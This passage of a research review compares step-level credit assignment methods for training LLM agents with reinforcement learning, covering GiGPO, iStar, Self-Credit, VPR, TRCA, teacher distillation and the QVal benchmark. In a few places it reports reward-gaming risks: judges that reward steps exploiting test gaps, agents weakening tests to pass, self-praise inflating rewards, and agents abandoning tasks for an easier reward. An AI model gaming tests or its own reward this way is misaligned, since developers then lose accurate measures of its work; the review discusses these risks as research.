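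One way to estimate Q is to average the results of all rollouts that took the same action from the same state, then train a model on those averages so that it can also score steps that appeared only once. AgentPRM, the method in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), uses learned Q-values. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) group AgentPRM with GiGPO because both rely on identical states. They also warn that a fixed reward model may score actions inaccurately if they were not in its training data.

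A trainer can instead create the data it needs by running new attempts from the middle of a session, as Math-Shepherd does for mathematics. For agents, this quickly requires a lot of computation. Running eight continuations from each of the first 39 steps of a 40-step repair takes about 6,200 extra steps, or 156 times the length of the original rollout. The estimates are still noisy. With a true success rate of 50%, an estimate from eight attempts has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Detecting that one step raised the chance of success by 5 points, at two standard errors, would take about 800 continuations from before the step and 800 from after it. Feng and colleagues rejected extra rollouts at every state because of the computation required.

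*Temporal-difference learning* avoids the extra rollouts by learning from changes in its own predictions. The trainer fits a model of V and scores each step by

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is any reward received at step t and γ is the discount. If the predicted chance that the DeepChem repair will pass rises from 0.30 to 0.45 after the agent reproduces the bug, that step earns about +0.15 (without discounting). The same quantity tells the trainer how to correct the model, because the prediction before the step should have been closer to the one after it. Information about the final result then spreads backwards over many updates. A second method, also called AgentPRM, estimates step values in this way.

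The second network in proximal policy optimization (PPO) does much the same job, so comparing PPO with GRPO gives some idea of how well learned predictions work. In Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO had a success rate of 54.4%, against 72.8% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly better than GRPO, at 80.4% against 77.6%. A learned predictor is not necessarily better than GRPO's group average, because it has to learn from the same sparse rewards and its errors carry over into the credit given to each step.

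*Hindsight scoring*, the approach behind HCAPO, reverses the question. It asks how much more likely an action looks once the result is known. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the example with two links, the agent chose A half the time overall but every time it succeeded, so the ratio is 2. Multiplying by V, which is 1/3, gives a Q of 2/3, the same value as before. The formula adds no information of its own. The gain, if there is one, comes from having a language model estimate the probability on the left, which it might do from a single rollout by using what it already knows about the task. But a model that has been told the repair succeeded may also find every step sensible in retrospect, including the ten minutes in the wrong file.

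### Dividing the total among the steps

Progress attribution, used in SPA-RL, trains a model to assign each step a contribution so that the contributions in a rollout add up to its final result. This is close to the procedure Jia and colleagues analysed, and it too needs many rollouts to narrow down how to divide the total. If the agent opens the same irrelevant file in every successful rollout but not in failed ones, the model will give that step credit.

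Liu and colleagues' method, iStar, reaches a similar result without predicting numbers. It trains a second language model alongside the agent, using pairs of rollouts in which one did better than the other. The training objective, an adaptation of direct preference optimization, makes the second model raise the probability of the better rollout relative to the worse one, compared with a recent copy of the agent. The reward for a step is then

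r_t = β log [π_φ(a_t) / π_old(a_t)],

where π_φ(a_t) is the probability that the second model gives to the agent's reasoning and command at step t, π_old(a_t) is the probability under the agent's recent copy, and β is a scaling constant. If the second model considers the step 1.5 times as likely as the agent did, the reward is about 0.41β. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and the score for the whole rollout divides into step scores automatically.

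iStar normalises these rewards over all steps in the group and adds them to the usual score for the whole rollout. Unlike GiGPO, it can reward a good step in a failed attempt, and it doesn't need two rollouts to reach the same state. Liu and colleagues prove that the training objective is equivalent to learning a reward for each step from preferences between rollouts. This is a result about the form of the reward. It does not show that the model has divided the credit correctly after finite training.

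How iStar combines outcome and step rewards seems to matter. In single runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, outcome rewards alone gave 76.6% success. Adding the step rewards directly to the outcome reward gave 81.3%, and computing the two scores separately before adding them gave 89.1%. Rewarding single tokens instead of whole steps gave 82.0%, and Liu and colleagues attribute this lower rate to noise. In VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, the game's own step penalties raised success by only 1.6 points over outcome rewards, compared with 7.1 for the learned step rewards. The penalties apply to every move, so they encourage the agent to finish quickly without identifying which moves were good.

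### Asking the agent which steps mattered

In long sessions, an agent's transcript may become too long for it to read at once, so the agent has to replace it with a summary. *Self-Credit* has the agent end each summary by citing the earlier turns that were decisive, usually two to five. These citations are a first guess at which turns deserve credit. An agent could undermine them by citing every turn, so the trainer checks the guess against other attempts at the same task.

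The tasks in this work involve searching for documents, which makes turns fairly easy to compare. Two searches match if the documents they share make up at least 60% of all the documents that either returned. Two page openings match if they opened the same document. The trainer then multiplies the GRPO score of each cited turn by a weight:

| Who cites a matching turn | Weight in a successful rollout | Weight in a failed rollout |
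|---|---|---|
| At least two successful rollouts, no failed ones | 2.5 | – |
| Both successful and failed rollouts | 1 | 1 |
| At least two failed rollouts, no successful ones | – | 1.5, falling to 1 during training |
| One rollout only | 1.5 | 1 |

Turns that the agent didn't cite keep a weight of 1. If 3 of 16 rollouts succeed, each success scores +2.08 and each failure −0.48. A search cited by two successful rollouts and no failed ones then scores +5.2, while a search cited only by failed rollouts, and by at least two of them, starts at −0.72. The weights change the size of a score but never its sign, so a wasted search in a successful rollout still scores +2.08, and a good search in a failed rollout is still discouraged.

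Experiments on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents, suggest that comparing rollouts is essential. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained with the full method answered 40.6% of test questions. When the trainer boosted every cited turn in successful rollouts without comparing them, accuracy fell to 28.9%. SUPO, an earlier method that has the agent write summaries but gives every turn the same credit, reached 32.1%, so the smaller agent's citations were not useful by themselves. Without the extra penalty for turns that failed rollouts had in common, accuracy was even lower, at 26.5%, and the agent learned to keep searching without committing to an answer. The citations did help, since replacing them with randomly chosen turns reduced accuracy to 32.5%.

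### How large are the gains?

The table gives success rates for training with outcome rewards alone and for training that adds step credit. The outcome-only method is GRPO in Feng and colleagues' rows, RLOO in Liu and colleagues' rows, and SUPO in the last row. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others.

| Source and method | Task | Model size | Outcome only | With step credit | Added cost |
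|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, GiGPO | ALFWorld, up to 50 steps | 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.1% | About 0.15% more time |
| Feng and colleagues, GiGPO | ALFWorld, up to 50 steps | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.2% | No extra rollouts |
| Feng and colleagues, GiGPO | WebShop, up to 15 steps | 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% | No extra rollouts |
| Liu and colleagues, iStar | WebShop | 7 billion | 77.4% | 86.5% | Training a second model |
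| Liu and colleagues, iStar | VisualSokoban | 7 billion | 86.3% | 91.7% | Training a second model |
| *Self-Credit* | BrowseComp-Plus, up to 100 turns | 32 billion | 36.9% | 47.0% | Citations and matching |

GiGPO's gains are the easiest to interpret because it uses exactly the same rollouts as GRPO. Its grouping and arithmetic added 0.54 seconds to a training round of about 363 seconds, or about 0.15%. Feng and colleagues report the increase as below 0.002%, but the percent sign seems to be a mistake. They averaged the results over three runs and used the same settings for every method.

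Using shared settings makes a comparison fair in one respect, but the baseline may still perform worse than it could. Liu and colleagues also used GRPO to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the model Feng and colleagues used, on WebShop. Their agent succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 66.1% in Feng and colleagues' experiment. That 14-point difference between the two GRPO baselines is larger than the 9-point gain Feng and colleagues report for GiGPO. When Liu and colleagues ran GiGPO, it reached 84.1%, only 4 points above their GRPO result, and the spread between runs was nearly as large as that gain. On VisualSokoban, GiGPO scored 85.9% and GRPO 85.6%. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from a weak baseline. Liu and colleagues' figures are probably all a little optimistic, because they use each method's best validation score.

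Feng and colleagues also trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, using at most four turns. Their 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 42.1% over seven datasets, compared with 32.5% for Search-R1, an earlier agent trained on outcomes. About half of the lead came from one dataset, Bamboogle, where their agent scored 64.1% and Search-R1 scored 26.4%. On the other six, the lead averaged 4.9 points.

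Methods are harder to compare at equal compute when they change how the agent works. iStar needs no additional rollouts, but it must train and store a second model, and Liu and colleagues list the memory this takes as a limitation. On WebShop, iStar reached RLOO's final score in about half as many training rounds, which saves rollouts, but the total compute saved depends on how much compute the second model uses.

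*Self-Credit* gave all methods the same number of updates and rollouts, but the rollouts differed greatly in length. At 8 billion parameters, its agent took about 38 turns per test question, while the GRPO agent took 11. The GRPO agent could not summarise, so it had to stop when its transcript was full. The 13-point gap between them therefore combines the effects of better credit and longer sessions. The comparison with SUPO at 32 billion parameters is fairer because both agents wrote summaries and took about 40 turns. However, it used only 83 test questions, so the 10-point gain is about eight more correct answers, and SUPO's results varied by 4.6 points between runs.

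In the same experiments, GiGPO's step credit sometimes produced a worse agent than GRPO, which trains on outcomes alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO beat GRPO by 4.9 points with the larger model but fell 1.6 points short with the smaller one. After training on similar research questions, an agent based on Gemma4-E4B, a small open model, scored 13.3% with GiGPO, 34.3% with GRPO and 39.2% with *Self-Credit* on GAIA, a test that involves reasoning and web browsing. It had scored 23.4% before any training.

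The details suggest two possible explanations. First, discounting rewards short routes, so it may have encouraged the agent to guess early. The smaller BrowseComp-Plus agent trained with GiGPO stopped after 6.7 turns on average and never opened a document that contained the answer. Second, the experiments matched states by the similarity of their text, which may have compared pages that only looked alike. Neither explanation has been tested separately. *GAGPO* (2026) identifies another weakness, the noise in GiGPO's step scores. It changed only GiGPO's credit assignment and found that the step scores in ALFWorld varied less and that training updates were smoother.

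### Judges that learn to check steps

The methods so far produce step scores for training an agent, but outcomes can also train a separate model to judge steps by reading them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gives a judge model a problem and a proposed solution. The judge reasons about the solution, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The step labels are not rewarded directly, but GRPO applies its score to the whole response, so reasoning that finds real errors becomes more likely.

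This worked well in mathematics. On ProcessBench, where the judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong. It beat every other trained judge in the comparison, including a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels. The improvement depended on the written reasoning. A sister model improved by 13.9 points with reasoning, but by only 0.7 when it gave its labels without it.

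The same work tested ImplicitPRM, which computes step scores from changes in probability, much as iStar does. It scored 26.7 on ProcessBench when trained on the same 3,200 solutions, and 41.5 when trained on 197,000. iStar's scores may not be equally poor, since it differs in several ways, including that it keeps learning from the agent's newest rollouts. But the results suggest that a step signal can improve training without being good at locating errors. Training averages over thousands of rollouts, so it may only need scores that are right somewhat more often than wrong, whereas finding the step that went wrong in one particular rollout would require much more accurate scores.

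The paper explains the success in mathematics with a bound on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

The first term is how uncertain the outcome D is, in bits, before the judge reasons. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate P_e. The third is how uncertain the outcome would still be if one knew which steps were valid. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the judge can't tell which before reasoning but is right 95% of the time afterward. If valid steps guarantee a correct answer, its reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0, or about 0.71 bits of information about the steps. If valid steps leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the bound is negative and doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

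Agent tasks are closer to the second case. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or explored for too long, even if no single step was invalid. On AgentProcessBench, where judges must find the first error in an agent's session, the method improved average accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 points across three models. The best trained judge reached 49.1%, so it still missed the first error in about half the sessions. One 8-billion-parameter judge gained 17.2 points on sessions from GAIA but lost 3.2 on those from a question-answering dataset.

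Training can also improve the judge's outcome predictions while making its step labels worse. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy on outcomes kept rising while accuracy on steps peaked early and then fell. The authors think the model had found shortcuts for recognising bad solutions. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses begin to shorten. Both signs can be checked without step labels.

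These experiments trained judges but did not use them to train agents. Such a judge can score a step without knowing how the rollout ended, as in direct step judgement, but it learns its standards from outcomes. If solutions that exploit a gap in the tests count as correct during the judge's training, that training favors high scores for the steps that exploit the gap.

### Rare successes and unfamiliar states

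All of these methods need successes to learn from. If every attempt in a group fails, GiGPO compares steps whose returns are all 0, apart from any penalties for invalid commands, and *Self-Credit* multiplies a score of 0 by its weights. iStar has no better rollout to pair with a worse one. A value model or iStar's second model can still score the steps of a failed group if it has already learned something useful from other tasks, but that requires the agent to have succeeded at something similar.

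The agents in these studies do succeed at some tasks early on. Before training, Feng and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and the larger one 14.8%. If all tasks were equally hard, about 72% of the smaller model's groups of eight attempts would contain no successes, so each training round of 16 groups would still include four or five with at least one. GRPO raised the smaller model's success rate to 72.8% without any step credit. More precise credit would be of little use on a task that the agent completes once in 10,000 attempts, because there would be almost no successes to assign credit for.

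Recorded demonstrations can sometimes provide the missing credit for each step. Zhang describes StepAgent, which infers the step rewards an expert seemed to be pursuing in successful sessions, then trains the agent on those rewards while gradually making the tasks harder. This suits work that people already do through tools or websites that keep a record. It won't help with tasks that no expert has done, and the agent picks up the habits of the experts who were recorded.

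Repeated states are a separate requirement, and GiGPO depends on them most. All eight attempts at the DeepChem repair start from the same code, but after 20 commands they will probably have read different files and made different edits. A trainer could treat sessions as being in the same state whenever their code is identical, but this would group an agent that has found the bug with one that is still guessing. It could instead group sessions with similar transcripts. Feng and colleagues did something like this for search questions, treating states as equal if their texts were more than 90% similar. If no states match, GiGPO's step scores are all zero and the method reduces to GRPO. A false match could do more damage, because it credits a step for a difference the step did not cause.

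Matching commands by what they revealed, as in *Self-Credit*, may transfer better to software, since two agents could search for different words and still find the same faulty function. But someone has to define a suitable match for each kind of task, and the method assumes that turns contribute independently. *Self-Credit* acknowledges that this is only approximately true, since opening a document depends on the search that found it. In a software repair, the script that reproduces the bug and the edit that fixes it may each be useless without the other.

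iStar avoids the matching problem, and Liu and colleagues tested it on open-ended conversations in SOTOPIA, where two agents with private goals talk to each other. There was no program to check the result, so GPT-4o scored how far the agent had achieved its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. With a model of 8 billion parameters in the harder scenarios, iStar raised the score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself, and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues call these gains of 14% and 48%, but they are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%. The results show that the method can run on a model's verdict about a whole conversation. They are weak evidence that it helps much there.

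The longest sessions in these studies averaged about 40 turns in the main comparisons, similar to the software repair but far short of work that takes many hours. Most of the agents had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter agent worked only on search questions. Stronger models may have less need for step-by-step credit, since they succeed more often and waste fewer steps. Longer tasks may increase the need, because uniform credit gets noisier as sessions grow. The experiments don't separate these effects. Emadi's result suggests that longer sessions could eventually defeat every method that divides the outcome among steps, because none can recover evidence that the outcome has lost. That evidence would have to come from another source, such as a judge who looks at the step itself.

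## What is gained by judging each step directly?

Someone watching the DeepChem repair can see that the agent has opened the wrong file before the tests run. Judging each step directly is meant to use this kind of evidence. The judge can be a program, a rubric, a language model or a teacher model that scores every word. This approach has produced large gains in games where a program can work out the right move, but smaller and less consistent gains in other tasks. Most of the methods also keep an outcome reward, so their results don't show how well step judgements work alone.

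### How a weak judge can beat a reliable outcome

Suppose that at step 12 the agent can either reproduce the bug or start editing straight away, and that reproducing it raises the chance of a successful repair from 49% to 51%. The tests never make mistakes. To learn from test results that reproducing the bug is better, the trainer has to compare rollouts that made each choice. The difference between the two groups reaches two standard errors when each contains about

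n = 8σ² / Δ²

rollouts, where Δ is the true difference and σ² is the variance of a single result. Here Δ is 0.02 and σ² is 0.25, so the trainer needs 5,000 rollouts of each kind, or 10,000 in total.

Now suppose a judge looks only at step 12 and gives the right verdict 60% of the time. It approves of reproducing the bug in 60% of cases and of editing straight away in 40%. Δ is now 0.2 and σ² is 0.24, so 48 rollouts of each kind are enough, or 96 in total, about 100 times fewer than before. Fewer are needed even though the judge is often wrong and the tests never are, because the test result also depends on the other 39 steps.

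This advantage shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse. At 52% accuracy the judge needs about a quarter as many rollouts as the tests, and at 51% it has no advantage. The judge also has to assess each of the 40 steps separately, while one test result carries information about all of them. If every step offered a similar choice, the judge would give 96 × 40 = 3,840 verdicts, compared with 10,000 test results. That is about 100 times fewer rollouts but only about 2.6 times fewer evaluations, so an expensive judge could cost more than it saves.

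The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are random. Suppose instead that the judge is always right about 24 of the 40 steps and always wrong about the other 16, which is still 60% accuracy. If each good choice adds 2 percentage points to the pass rate and an agent that chooses at random passes half the time, an agent that learned every choice correctly would pass 90% of the time. An agent trained on this judge's verdicts would pass only 58% of the time, because it would learn the wrong choice at 16 steps, and more data would reinforce those mistakes. Outcome training would need its 10,000 rollouts, but it would get all 40 choices right. Language-model judges probably make both random and systematic errors, since a model tends to repeat its verdict on similar steps, and an agent may also learn to exploit the systematic errors.

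### Programs that check each move

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) nearly eliminated judge error in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*. Their method, VPR, trains a model to play a game by scoring its moves with a program that can solve the game. A move earns +1 if the solver would choose it or rates it equally good, 0 if it is legal but not preferred, and −1 if it is illegal. In Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, the preferred moves begin a shortest solution. In Sudoku, they are correct entries in the cells that are easiest to determine, and a wrong entry earns −1.

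The Minesweeper solver uses only the information available to the player. It calculates each cell's chance of containing a mine from all the layouts consistent with the board. It prefers safe cells and certain flags, or the least risky guess if there are none. An agent that makes that guess and hits a mine still earns +1, because the score depends on the quality of the decision, not its result.

At each point in a game, the model proposes four moves, and VPR compares each move's score with the average of the four. If they score +1, 0, 0 and −1, the average is 0, so training encourages the first move and discourages the last. VPR then plays one of the highest-scoring moves. It uses no outcome reward and passes no later reward back to earlier moves. Its updates therefore resemble those of approval-only training, with the solver's scores accounting for how a move affects the rest of the game.

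The table shows the share of games a 4-billion-parameter model solved after each kind of training. VinePPO is an outcome-derived method that estimates the value of each position by continuing the game from it, in this case three times.

| Game | Before training | GRPO | VinePPO | VPR | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 28.4% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 0.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 100% |
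| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 32.6% | 78.6% |

The Sudoku puzzles had 40 blanks, so solving one takes 40 correct steps, the same number as the example repair. If entries succeeded independently and any mistake lost the puzzle, GRPO's 29% solve rate would correspond to an error rate of about 3% per entry, and VPR's 80.6% to about 0.5%. VinePPO probably did badly because continuations from most positions failed, so it had little to compare.

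The comparison has some weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues matched the number of responses at the first move of each update but not the total compute, and the spread they report comes from repeated tests of one trained model, not from repeated training. VPR also steers play towards good positions, which helps the model independently of the step scores. A version without the four-way comparison or the steering solved 22.6% of Sokoban games, which suggests that the step scores account for most of the improvement over GRPO.

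Another experiment added random judge errors by swapping the scores of preferred and merely legal Sokoban moves. With 20% of these labels flipped, the model solved 14.6% of games, and with 40% flipped it solved 16.8%. The difference is within the noise. Both results are a little above GRPO's 12.2%, so a judge with roughly 60% accuracy and random errors did at least as well as a perfect outcome signal, as the calculation would suggest. But the errors removed most of VPR's advantage at this amount of training.

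Training on the games helped only modestly with other tasks. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and all three games, then tested it on household chores in ALFWorld and shopping in WebShop. With VPR it completed 16.1% of the chores, compared with 11.0% when the game training used GRPO. Its partial-credit score in WebShop rose from 32.8 to 42.0, but it bought exactly the right product in only 1.3% of attempts, up from 0.6%.

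A program that can score every move can usually play the game better than the model it trains, so these results matter mainly if a less reliable scorer can replace the solver. Yuan and colleagues tried such a scorer on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent uses tools and talks to a simulated user. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, proposed actions in each situation the agent reached, and the agent's actions scored well if they matched these proposals. On held-out retail tasks the agent succeeded 55.3% of the time, compared with 43.4% for GRPO. On airline tasks the figures were 46.4% and 34.8%, but with only 23 test tasks the gap is fewer than three tasks.

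In telecoms, which the agent had not trained on, VPR reached 22.5%, slightly above the untrained model's 20.2% and well above GRPO's 13.5%. But it solved only 4.4% of tasks in all three attempts, down from 7.0% before training. The study didn't test whether the agent could have learned as much by imitating the stronger model, so some of the gain may come from access to that model, whichever way training uses it.

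### Rubrics for what an action changed

Software repair has no solver that can rank every possible command, but we can still check whether a command achieved something useful. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each action by comparing the situation before and after it. Before training begins, a language model writes a list of criteria for each type of task. Some criteria reward finding relevant information, some reward completing part of the task, and others penalise commands that the environment can't execute. The method runs no judge model during training, which keeps its computing needs low.

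TRCA adds two weighted scores. One, with a weight of 0.2, rewards an action each time it meets a criterion. The other, with a weight of 0.8, rewards only the first action in the rollout to meet it. Suppose the rubric for a software repair lists four pieces of evidence worth 0.25 each, and one is the function that stores the dataset's length. The first time the agent finds that function, it earns 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.25. If it opens the function again, it earns only 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

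These scores are most useful when every attempt fails. Zhang and colleagues sampled rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model early in training and found that 96.5% failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet human annotators and a language-model judge found that 72.2% of the actions in the failed rollouts carried a useful signal, such as a valid command or measurable progress. When a group contains no success, GRPO learns nothing from it, but TRCA can still learn which actions made progress.

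In ALFWorld, the smaller of two models succeeded 92.0% of the time with TRCA and 77.9% with GRPO, while the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 94.5% of the time with TRCA and 83.3% with GRPO. GraphGPO, an outcome-derived method that maps how states in different rollouts connect to successful endings, did almost as well as TRCA, reaching 91.7% with the smaller model and 93.3% with the larger one. TRCA's lead over GraphGPO was slightly larger in WebShop, at 78.4% against 75.5% for the smaller model and 83.8% against 80.3% for the larger one.

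The benefit is clearer in the speed of learning. On ALFWorld tasks that require moving two objects, TRCA reached 69.2% after 3,840 rollouts, while GRPO reached only 46.7% after 6,400. On tasks that require cooling an object, TRCA reached 53.8% after 3,840 rollouts, and GRPO reached 57.7% after 6,400. Rubrics may therefore help most at the start, when there are too few successes for outcome-derived credit to work well.

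TRCA still uses the final outcome. It adds the rubric scores to the outcome reward, sums the rewards from each step onwards, and adds a separate score for the whole rollout. Zhang and colleagues tested TRCA without each of the rubric scores, but did not test the rubric without the outcome reward. Because TRCA passes later rewards back to earlier steps, it also lacks the protection that approval-only training is meant to offer.

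### Language models as judges

A language model can judge steps for which nobody has written criteria. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent judges itself. Before each action, it writes a short assessment of whether it is making progress. A positive assessment earns +0.1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. The trainer adds up these scores over the rollout, combines the total with the outcome reward and gives the result to GRPO. Every step in the rollout therefore receives the same credit, even though the agent judges steps individually. The assessments help by giving different rewards to rollouts that would otherwise have equal ones.

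Part of the benefit is independent of rewards, because writing an assessment can also help the agent choose its next action. Wang and colleagues measured the two effects separately. The table gives success rates for two of their three benchmarks.

| Task and model size | GRPO | With assessments before each action | With assessments also used as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.7 billion | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
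| ALFWorld, 4 billion | 86.7% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 83.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| WebShop, 1.7 billion | 32.0% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| WebShop, 4 billion | 71.9% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 65.6% | 76.6% | 80.5% |

The assessments account for most of the improvement in four of the six rows and about half in the other two. Using them as rewards added between 0.8 and 8.5 points. Wang and colleagues gave these rewards no weight for the first 40 updates, full weight from updates 50 to 70, and phased them out by update 80. Phasing them out matters because an agent that praised itself at all 40 steps of a repair would earn a reward of 4 at full weight, while a successful repair earns 1.

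Other systems use separate judges but also turn the step scores into a score for the whole rollout. *SeekJudge* (2026) evaluates computer-use agents by placing each step in one of nine classes, whose scores are set by a human rubric. In its main training method, only the average step score affects the update, so all steps in a rollout again get the same credit. The 35-billion-parameter agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) learned from an outcome reward and rubric scores for attempts that nearly succeeded. Such scores can distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones, but they don't solve credit assignment within a rollout.

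### Word-by-word scores from a teacher

On-policy distillation provides a much denser signal. The student, which is the agent in training, writes a rollout, and a teacher model reads the same text and estimates how likely it would have been to write each token (a word or part of a word). A token's score is

d = log π_teacher − log π_student,

where each π is the probability that the model gives to the token. If the teacher gives the start of a command a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the score is log 3, or about +1.1, so training makes that command more likely. The method is "on-policy" because the student produced the text, so the teacher comments on situations the student actually gets into.

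In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, but it is given extra information that the agent won't have in use, such as a list of relevant skills. Neither the teacher nor the student needs to know how the rollout ended. But if the extra information includes a reference answer, someone must have already solved the task.

Token scores are hard to turn into a judgement of a decision, because the teacher may give low scores to the agent's wording even when it would take the same action. *SAPD* (2026) adds up the scores of the tokens in each command, leaving out the reasoning before it, and compares the totals for several commands written in response to the same history. If the teacher scores every command in that situation too highly by the same amount, the comparison removes the error. But if it scores every token slightly too highly, longer commands receive too much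 credit.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compared ways of using a teacher to train search agents. Training directly on the teacher's token scores gave an average accuracy of 30.9% after 50 updates and did worse than GRPO on one of the tests. Training with GRPO on outcome rewards, and using the teacher's scores only to adjust each step's credit, raised the average to 37.5%.

A larger comparison gives less reason for optimism. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang et al., 2026) compared agents trained with GRPO and with each of ten self-distillation methods, all of which also used task rewards. The 132 training runs covered four benchmarks and models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, and took over 12,000 GPU-hours. Every method beat GRPO on at least one of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model size, but only PCSD (54.3) and AgentOPSD (51.3) beat GRPO's overall average of 49.7.

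The results varied widely between tasks. With the 2-billion-parameter model, a method called Skill-SD raised ALFWorld success to 74.3%, compared with 28.5% for GRPO, while another, ADRS, reached only 13.0%. GRPO+OPSD had the best WebShop results at all three model sizes, but it reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld success from 34.1% before training to 1.5%. In the version of GRPO+OPSD that Zhong and colleagues used, the extra training term doesn't depend on the teacher's scores, so the method's lead in WebShop isn't evidence that a teacher judges steps well.

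Each combination had only one training run per method, and each run lasted 100 updates, so some methods may have scored poorly by chance or because they improve slowly at first. The eight evaluations of each trained agent measure how much its performance varies, but not how much results vary between training runs. Even so, the original papers had reported repeated evaluations for only one of the ten methods, which makes the gains they claimed hard to interpret.

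### Do the signals identify good actions?

Training results are a poor way to compare judges because so much else affects them. For example, Feng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both trained with GRPO on WebShop, and their results differ by 14 points, which is more than TRCA's 8.8-point gain over GRPO on the same task.

*QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler et al., 2026) tests step signals without training an agent. For a given situation and possible action, it uses a strong reference agent to estimate Q, the expected final reward after that action. A good signal should rank actions in the same order as their Q-values. Suppose reproducing the DeepChem bug has a Q of 0.6, reading an unrelated file 0.4 and deleting the dataset code 0.1. A judge that scores them 9, 7 and 2 ranks them correctly, while one that scores them 7, 9 and 2 swaps the first two.

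Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 21 methods from seven families in four environments, with six open models as judges. Simple prompting consistently beat recent methods from the research literature. Methods from the same family tended to perform alike, and the pattern held across model sizes and environments. Proposed dense signals include a model's own confidence, self-distillation and text-embedding similarity. Asking a model for a judgement may therefore be a better starting point than deriving one from its probabilities. This fits the uneven results for self-distillation, although a signal that ranks actions well could still work badly in training.

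QVal measures how well a signal predicts outcomes, which is only part of what a safety-minded developer would want. Weakening the tests may have a high Q-value if it lets an agent pass. A judge that marks this down would score worse on QVal, even though it better reflects what the developer wanted. Q-values also depend on the reference agent, since a difficult rewrite may be the best choice only for an agent strong enough to finish it.

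### Denser rewards and model size

Even an accurate signal may not suit every agent. *The Horizon Gap* discusses *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), which compared rewards for agents that plan trips. Smaller models did best with a staged reward that changed during training, while a 7-billion-parameter model did best with a dense reward that gave detailed partial credit throughout. Rewarding only complete success was competitive but was not the best choice at any size. The experiment varied how finely the reward measured progress, so it did not test whether a judge should assess individual steps.

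The dense reward that worked best for the larger model at planning trips also lowered its average accuracy on other information-seeking tasks to well below what it was before reinforcement learning. With a less detailed reward, the model kept more of its general ability and planned trips nearly as well. A developer who tested only trip planning, the training task, would have chosen the dense reward and missed this loss.

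In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), sparse rewards reached 68% success, against 54% for a simple dense reward. The paper's analysis attributes 70% of that gap to the sparse run's learning rate, which was three times as high. Much of the rest arose because 26.5% of the dense reward's training signal went to routine lookups that didn't separate good attempts from bad ones. A badly chosen dense reward can do far worse. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents rewarded for predicting their next observation learned to predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

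### When the outcome takes 90 days

In all the training experiments above, the agent could have been scored as soon as its session ended. A reliable score that arrives late may be less useful than a mediocre one available immediately. Suppose a firm trains an agent to choose job candidates but must wait 90 days to assess each choice. Training can then complete only about four rounds a year, whereas Golubev and colleagues' software agent needed more than 100.

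Making more decisions at once doesn't remove the delay. The firm could collect 10,000 outcomes in the first round, enough to detect a 2-point effect, but it would still wait another 90 days to learn how the updated agent performs. It could instead start a new batch every day and update the agent daily once results began to arrive. Each update would then rely on decisions that an older version of the agent made at least 90 days earlier, and the current agent may no longer make the same mistakes.

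Same-day review of each step would allow up to 90 daily rounds before the first outcome arrived. A judge with 60% accuracy and random errors would need only about 96 rollouts to detect the same 2-point effect. The case for judging steps directly is therefore much stronger here than in software repair, where tests take minutes, even if the judge is no more accurate here.

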